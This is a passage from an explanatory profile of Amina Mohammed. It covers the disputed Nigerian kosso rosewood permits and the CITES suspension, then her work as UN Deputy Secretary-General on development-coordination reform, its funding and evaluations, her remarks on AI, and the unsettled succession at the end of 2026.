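The CITES Standing Committee, which oversees how countries apply the convention, discussed the trade later in November 2017. Some governments doubted that the trade was legal. China and Nigeria replied that their officials already checked every permit with each other. The committee told countries to reject Nigerian kosso permits unless the secretariat had confirmed that they were authentic. The secretariat circulated this instruction in CITES's *Verification of permits and certificates issued by Nigeria for export of specimens* (2018). Such checks can catch forged permits, but not genuine ones that were issued too late.

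Nigeria also invited the secretariat to visit. Financial Nigeria's *New rosewood permits issued by Nigeria to be internationally verified* reported that EIA expected the visit to examine the "suspect issuance of thousands of CITES permits". Officials visited from 29 May to 2 June 2018 and instead assessed how Nigeria was running the system. Their report, CITES's fullest account of the trade, makes no finding about the January 2017 permits or about Mohammed.

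They found that Nigeria had no export quota for kosso and no recent scientific studies of how much it could safely cut. Officials filled in permits by hand, and some quantities looked altered. Loopholes in state law let traders export wood under genuine permits without meeting the convention's requirements, a practice that CITES called "lawful but awful". In roughly the first nine months of 2018, under Mohammed's successors, Nigeria authorised exports of more than 180,000 cubic metres, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *CITES bans African Rosewood trade from Nigeria*. That October, the committee suspended commercial trade in Nigerian kosso.

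By 2022 Nigeria had told CITES that its handwritten permits were open to abuse, and that it knew of cases of people paying bribes for permits or receiving them after export. It gave no names or dates. The admission makes EIA's account more plausible but does not show that Mohammed's permits were among those cases.

The suspension was still in place going into the committee's February 2025 meeting. To have it lifted, Nigeria must produce a sound non-detriment finding and show that it can verify the wood's legal origin. Nigeria was also still working towards electronic permits. CITES thought the 2018 suspension might have pushed illegal trade into neighbouring countries, and a wider suspension followed in 2022. EIA (2024) reported that China's kosso imports then fell to their lowest level since 2011, although smuggling continued.

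### What is documented, disputed and untested

Mohammed's statements show that she signed 2,992 permits on one day during a suspension she had introduced, and that her ministry approved at least one permit after the wood had left. The total number of permits is disputed. Neither side has explained why a permit dated 16 January is numbered 3,815 if she signed only 2,992, though the numbering may have had gaps or included earlier permits.

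EIA may have overestimated the amount of timber. Mohammed understood that exporters had not used about a quarter of her permits, which would leave roughly 2,240 used, consistent with the figure attributed to China's authorities. At EIA's average of three containers per permit, those permits would have covered about 6,700 containers, far fewer than the 12,000 EIA calculated.

The more serious dispute is over whether the permits covered wood already in China, and Mohammed's statements about this are hard to reconcile. She told TheCable that the permits were for future shipments, but she also said that some exporters had not used theirs because they could not ship before the suspension began on 31 December. If that was the shipping deadline, the permits that exporters did use, which she signed on 16 January, were for wood that had already been shipped.

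Her account makes sense if exporters with completed applications could still ship during the suspension. But in that case the stricter rules of 2 January applied, and each permit needed a non-detriment finding. It is doubtful that Nigeria could have made a sound finding, given how little science the visitors found in 2018.

Comparing the date of each permit with the bill of lading for its shipment would settle most of this, and Nigeria and China should both have the records. The bribery allegation would be harder to test, because that would require financial records, witnesses willing to be named, and probably the Interpol-supported criminal investigation that EIA asked Nigeria to open in 2017.

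## What has she done as Deputy Secretary-General and chair of the UN's development group?

Mohammed became Deputy Secretary-General in February 2017. Governments had created the post in December 1997, in the UN General Assembly's *Renewing the United Nations* (1998), to help the Secretary-General run the organisation. The deputy helps manage the Secretariat, acts for the Secretary-General at headquarters when he is away, and represents him at conferences. She is also supposed to get the UN's many bodies to work together, especially on economic and social questions, and to take on any other work he assigns her.

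The Secretary-General delegates all of these powers, so the deputy has only as much authority as he chooses to share. He appoints her after consulting governments, and her term cannot outlast his. António Guterres assigned Mohammed to carry out his reform of the UN's development work, which has been her largest job at the UN.

### What the chair can order

Since 2018 the Deputy Secretary-General has also chaired the UN Sustainable Development Group (UNSDG), a forum of 37 UN agencies, funds and departments that work on development. The head of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), one of its largest members, used to chair it.

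The chair has direct authority over one office, the Development Coordination Office, which is part of the Secretariat. It manages the UN's resident coordinators, who lead the UN's development agencies in each country. An Assistant Secretary-General runs the office and reports to Mohammed, who reports on it to governments every year.

She cannot tell the World Health Organization which programmes to run or make UNICEF close an office, because UN agencies have their own heads, budgets and governing bodies. In 2018, even the General Assembly had to call on the governments that sit on those bodies to make sure agencies paid more towards coordination.

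### Splitting coordination from UNDP

Before 2019, the resident coordinator was normally also UNDP's representative in the country. The coordinator therefore had to settle disputes among agencies while representing one of them, which competed with the others for donors' money. Guterres told governments that the arrangement relied too heavily on "personalities and goodwill", according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *91st plenary meeting* (2018). At the time, 129 resident coordinators covered 165 countries.

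Guterres set out his proposals in two reports in 2017. The ambassadors of Algeria and Denmark then led negotiations among governments, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 72/279 by consensus on 31 May 2018. The resolution, *Repositioning of the United Nations development system* (2018), separated the two jobs and made the resident coordinator the UN's highest-ranking development official in each country.

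Resident coordinators now report to the Secretary-General and the host government on how well the UN is carrying out its plan for the country. They also assess the performance of the agencies' local heads, who contribute to assessments of the coordinator. But the local head of UNICEF, for example, still answers to UNICEF for its programme and reports to the coordinator only periodically, on UNICEF's contribution to the shared plan. The coordinator can influence an agency's representative but cannot dismiss them or take over the agency's money.

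Several delegations thanked Mohammed for helping to build agreement on the resolution, though such thanks are routine at the UN and prove little. Her responsibility for what followed is clear, because Guterres put her in charge of the team that had to set up the new system by 1 January 2019. He and the governments designed the system, and she has largely overseen putting it into practice.

### How the money works

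The Secretariat estimated that the new system would cost about $255 million a year. Guterres wanted to pay for it from the UN's regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory dues. The United States was pleased that the final text avoided this, and its delegate said the text had spared governments an increase of more than $200 million in that budget.

Governments agreed on three other sources of funding. UN agencies would double their existing contributions to coordination. Donors would make voluntary gifts to a trust fund, which the resolution described as support for the start-up period. The third source would be a 1 per cent levy on "tightly earmarked" grants, which donors give to an agency for a narrow purpose they choose.

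The levy on a tightly earmarked grant of $10 million is $100,000. If the donor adds it on top, the donor pays $10.1 million and the project gets the full amount. If the levy comes out of the grant, the project gets $9.9 million. A donor that gives the same $10 million to the agency's core budget, for the agency to spend as it sees fit, pays no levy. Contributions from local governments and cooperation between developing countries are also exempt.

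The levy gives donors a small reason to attach fewer conditions, but at 1 per cent it is unlikely to change many decisions. It also raises little money relative to the aid it covers, so the $36 million that Mohammed's office projected for 2025 would require $3.6 billion in eligible grants.

India's delegate warned on the day of the vote that all three sources were uncertain and could fall short. Funding did fall short in 2025, when the system received $236.1 million of the $281.8 million it needed, about a sixth less than its budget, according to the *Report of the Chair of the United Nations Sustainable Development Group* (2026). That income was also lower than the annual cost the Secretariat had estimated seven years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation.

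Guterres asked in 2023 for part of the money to come from the regular budget after all, according to InDepthNews's *A Rushed Restructuring May Make Things Worse*. In 2024 the General Assembly let the system draw $53 million from compulsory dues, and it renewed the permission in 2025. Agencies contributed another $79.4 million that year (UN Sustainable Development Group, 2026).

Voluntary gifts, by contrast, fell to their lowest level since the system began. Germany has been by far the largest donor, followed by Norway, Sweden and Spain. Agencies and compulsory dues seem to have supplied more than half of the income in 2025, although Guterres described the system as "dependent mostly on voluntary contributions" in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Raises Alarm over Funding Gap Facing UN Development System*. Voluntary gifts were still supposed to cover a large share of the costs, and donors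 did not give enough.

### What the evaluations found

The UN's main evidence that the reform works is a survey in which its Department of Economic and Social Affairs asks host governments whether resident coordinators have improved on the pre-2019 system.

| Share of host governments reporting an improvement | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 65% | 88% | 93% |
| Capacity to coordinate | 66% | 85% | 93% |
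| Impartiality | 59% | 89% | 92% |
| Focus on common results | 60% | 89% | 90% |
| Way into the UN system | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Less duplication | 56% | 81% | 88% |

The rise in impartiality is the most relevant result, because removing UNDP's conflict of interest was a central aim of the reform. The agreement across the questions is also encouraging. But the survey measures opinion, and by 2025 officials were being asked to compare the coordinators with a system that had ended six years earlier and that many of them may never have worked with.

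The scores also bear little relation to the system's resources. In 2024, only a third of resident coordinators' offices had all their core professional staff, yet 88 per cent of governments reported stronger leadership. Perhaps a good coordinator matters more than a fully staffed office. Governments may also have been rating their relationship with the coordinator, which can be good even when the office is understaffed.

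The agencies' own staff in each country, who can see more of how the system works, have been a little less enthusiastic. Their ratings of the coordinators' offices remained high in 2025 but slipped slightly overall, with a sharper drop for help with partnerships and fundraising. Mohammed's report attributes the sharper drop to agencies competing for less funding that year.

The UN's System-Wide Evaluation Office also independently reviewed 33 evaluations from 2021 to 2024 for recurring findings. In the United Nations' *Remarks at the Briefing with Member States on the Recalibration* (2026), Mohammed said the review had found that coordinators helped agencies align their policies and plan joint programmes, and made it easier for small agencies and those without a local office to take part. These are plausible benefits of having a coordinator who does not work for UNDP. However, she was making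 the case for the system to the governments that fund it, and she mentioned only favourable findings.

None of this shows that the reform has reduced poverty or improved health. Such effects would be hard to show, because a coordinator's work reaches people only through agencies and governments, whose results depend on many other things. Mohammed has instead cited some financial results. She told governments that the Joint SDG Fund, which pays for programmes run by several agencies together, had "unlocked" more than $8 billion, or $20 for every dollar it spent. That implies the fund spent about $400 million, less than the General Assembly had invited governments to give over a year and a half, at $290 million a year. Such ratios also tend to overstate a fund's effect, because some of the other investors might have put in their money anyway.

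The UN also reported $981.1 million in efficiency gains for 2025, according to the South Asian Herald (2026). If that is accurate, the savings were four times the coordination system's income. But the estimate is the UN's own, and agencies could have shared offices and back-office services without a new kind of coordinator. Sharing has also fallen short of the 2018 resolution's target of 50 per cent common premises by 2021. In 2025, 33 per cent of UN buildings were shared, although they housed 57 per cent of UN staff.

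### Cuts, objections and UN80

The shortage of money has weakened the system. Mohammed's office paused recruitment and shortened emergency assignments, and in 2024 it stopped adding candidates to the pool from which it selects coordinators. The new money from compulsory dues helped reverse some of this. The share of offices with all their core staff rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 64 per cent in 2025.

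Specialist help shrank over the same period. International deployments of peace and development advisers, who help country teams prevent conflict, fell by half in 2025. The number of countries with a human rights adviser fell from 42 to 36. The closure of UN political and peacekeeping missions has also raised the coordination system's costs, because missions pay half the cost of a coordinator who also serves as one of their deputy heads. When the mission in Iraq closed in 2025, the system had to pay the coordinator's full cost.

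Governments and agencies have objected more to paying for independent coordinators than to the idea of having them. Some agencies, which were cutting their own programmes, told Mohammed that they might not be able to pay their share. She answers that coordination costs only about 1.3 per cent of what the UN spends on its development operations and makes the rest of that spending more effective. She also argues that losing the coordinator's job has freed UNDP to concentrate on its own work.

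The 1.3 per cent figure is good evidence that the system is not extravagant, but it is less likely to persuade an agency that must cut something else to pay its share, particularly when the benefits go to the UN as a whole. Mohammed has acknowledged that the present model suffers from "low compliance rates and high administrative costs". She wants governments to make the funding more reliable through a General Assembly review due in the session that began in September 2026. This is close to what Guterres asked for in 2018. His argument has grown stronger since, but governments are less willing to pay than they were then.

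In 2018 Bangladesh, speaking for the least developed countries, said these countries would not support any reduction in the UN's presence on their territory. UN agencies have since begun to scale back their country offices because of funding cuts, and Mohammed cannot stop them. She wants coordinators to bring in experts from agencies that have left or never had an office, but she acknowledges in her 2026 report that coordinators "cannot and should not substitute" for the agencies' work.

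Much now depends on UN80, the cost-cutting and reform programme that Guterres launched in 2025. It includes moving jobs to cheaper cities, combining administrative services and merging some UN bodies. Global Issues' *UN faces 'race to bankruptcy' as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) reported that his revised budget kept $53 million for resident coordinators, when only 136 of the 193 member states had paid their dues in full.

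Mohammed presented her part of these changes to governments in April 2026 as a "recalibration". Coordinators' offices will employ a larger share of national staff and more junior staff, with skills matched to each country's needs instead of one standard model. Her headquarters office will reorganise into two divisions. She also wants the coordinators to do more with data, finance and private investors. All of this has to fit within the existing budget, which the system has not received in full. Tailoring the offices is sensible, but it will be difficult for them to do more with the same money.

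### Afghanistan and artificial intelligence

Mohammed has also worked as a diplomat, leading a UN mission to Afghanistan in January 2023 over the Taliban's restrictions on women. Her public remarks that year about recognising the Taliban government caused a dispute. Recognition is up to individual governments, so neither she nor Guterres could grant it.

Her message on artificial intelligence is mainly about who will benefit from it. At a meeting on AI capacity-building organised by China and Zambia in late September 2024, she asked governments to pool expertise and training data and to link AI centres across continents. She highlighted proposals for a global fund and a network to help developing countries build AI skills. The risks she named were the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, gender and geographic bias, and, without adequate guardrails, wider inequality. She did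 not mention people misusing AI or losing control of it, although a short speech on capacity-building is not a full account of her views.

She also promoted the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among governments on digital technology that committed them to creating an international scientific panel on AI. She did not write the compact, and her role has been to argue that AI should serve the SDGs. The proposals she highlighted came from an advisory body that reported to Guterres, who later opened the call for candidates for the panel. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, does most of the technical and diplomatic work. *News and Resources* (2026), from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, lists his negotiations and partnerships in detail.

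### The end of her term

Mohammed's term ends with Guterres's on 31 December 2026. In July she denied that she was running to succeed him and, according to Xinhua, that she had held "backdoor meetings" about it. She said it was the turn of Latin America and the Caribbean, and that the region could provide a woman for the job. In September she told Arise TV, a Nigerian broadcaster, that she was going home to Nigeria and would use her contacts to help the country and the continent. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that she said "No" when asked whether she would consider public office there.

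Her departure may be less orderly than she expected, because the Security Council has not agreed on the next Secretary-General. In its tenth straw poll, on 30 November, at least one of the five permanent members, which all have vetoes, opposed each of the eight candidates. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the head of the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. There was still no agreement on 4 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline* (2026).

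According to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026), the UN Charter has no rule for a vacancy in the office of Secretary-General, and no Secretary-General has ever finished a term without a replacement. There are two partial precedents. In 1950 the General Assembly extended Trygve Lie's term by three years without the Security Council's agreement. In 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash, the Council recommended U Thant as acting Secretary-General. Guterres has ruled out staying on as a caretaker, according to IANS's *UN may need contingency plan if Security Council deadlock on next Secretary-General* (2026).

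Some diplomats have suggested that one of the under-secretaries-general, the rank below Mohammed's, could fill the gap, while others have mentioned Mohammed herself. On 8 December, Deen (2026) reported in *Come January, Will the UN Remain Virtually Headless?* that people at the UN were informally discussing the idea of her serving as interim head. This is still far from a formal proposal, which would need the support of the Security Council and the General Assembly.

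Mohammed would not automatically take over if Guterres left on 31 December with no successor. The 1997 resolution lets the deputy act for the Secretary-General in his absence, but it does not mention a vacancy, and it ends her term no later than his. Her appointment should therefore expire when he leaves, and governments would have to make a new decision to keep her.
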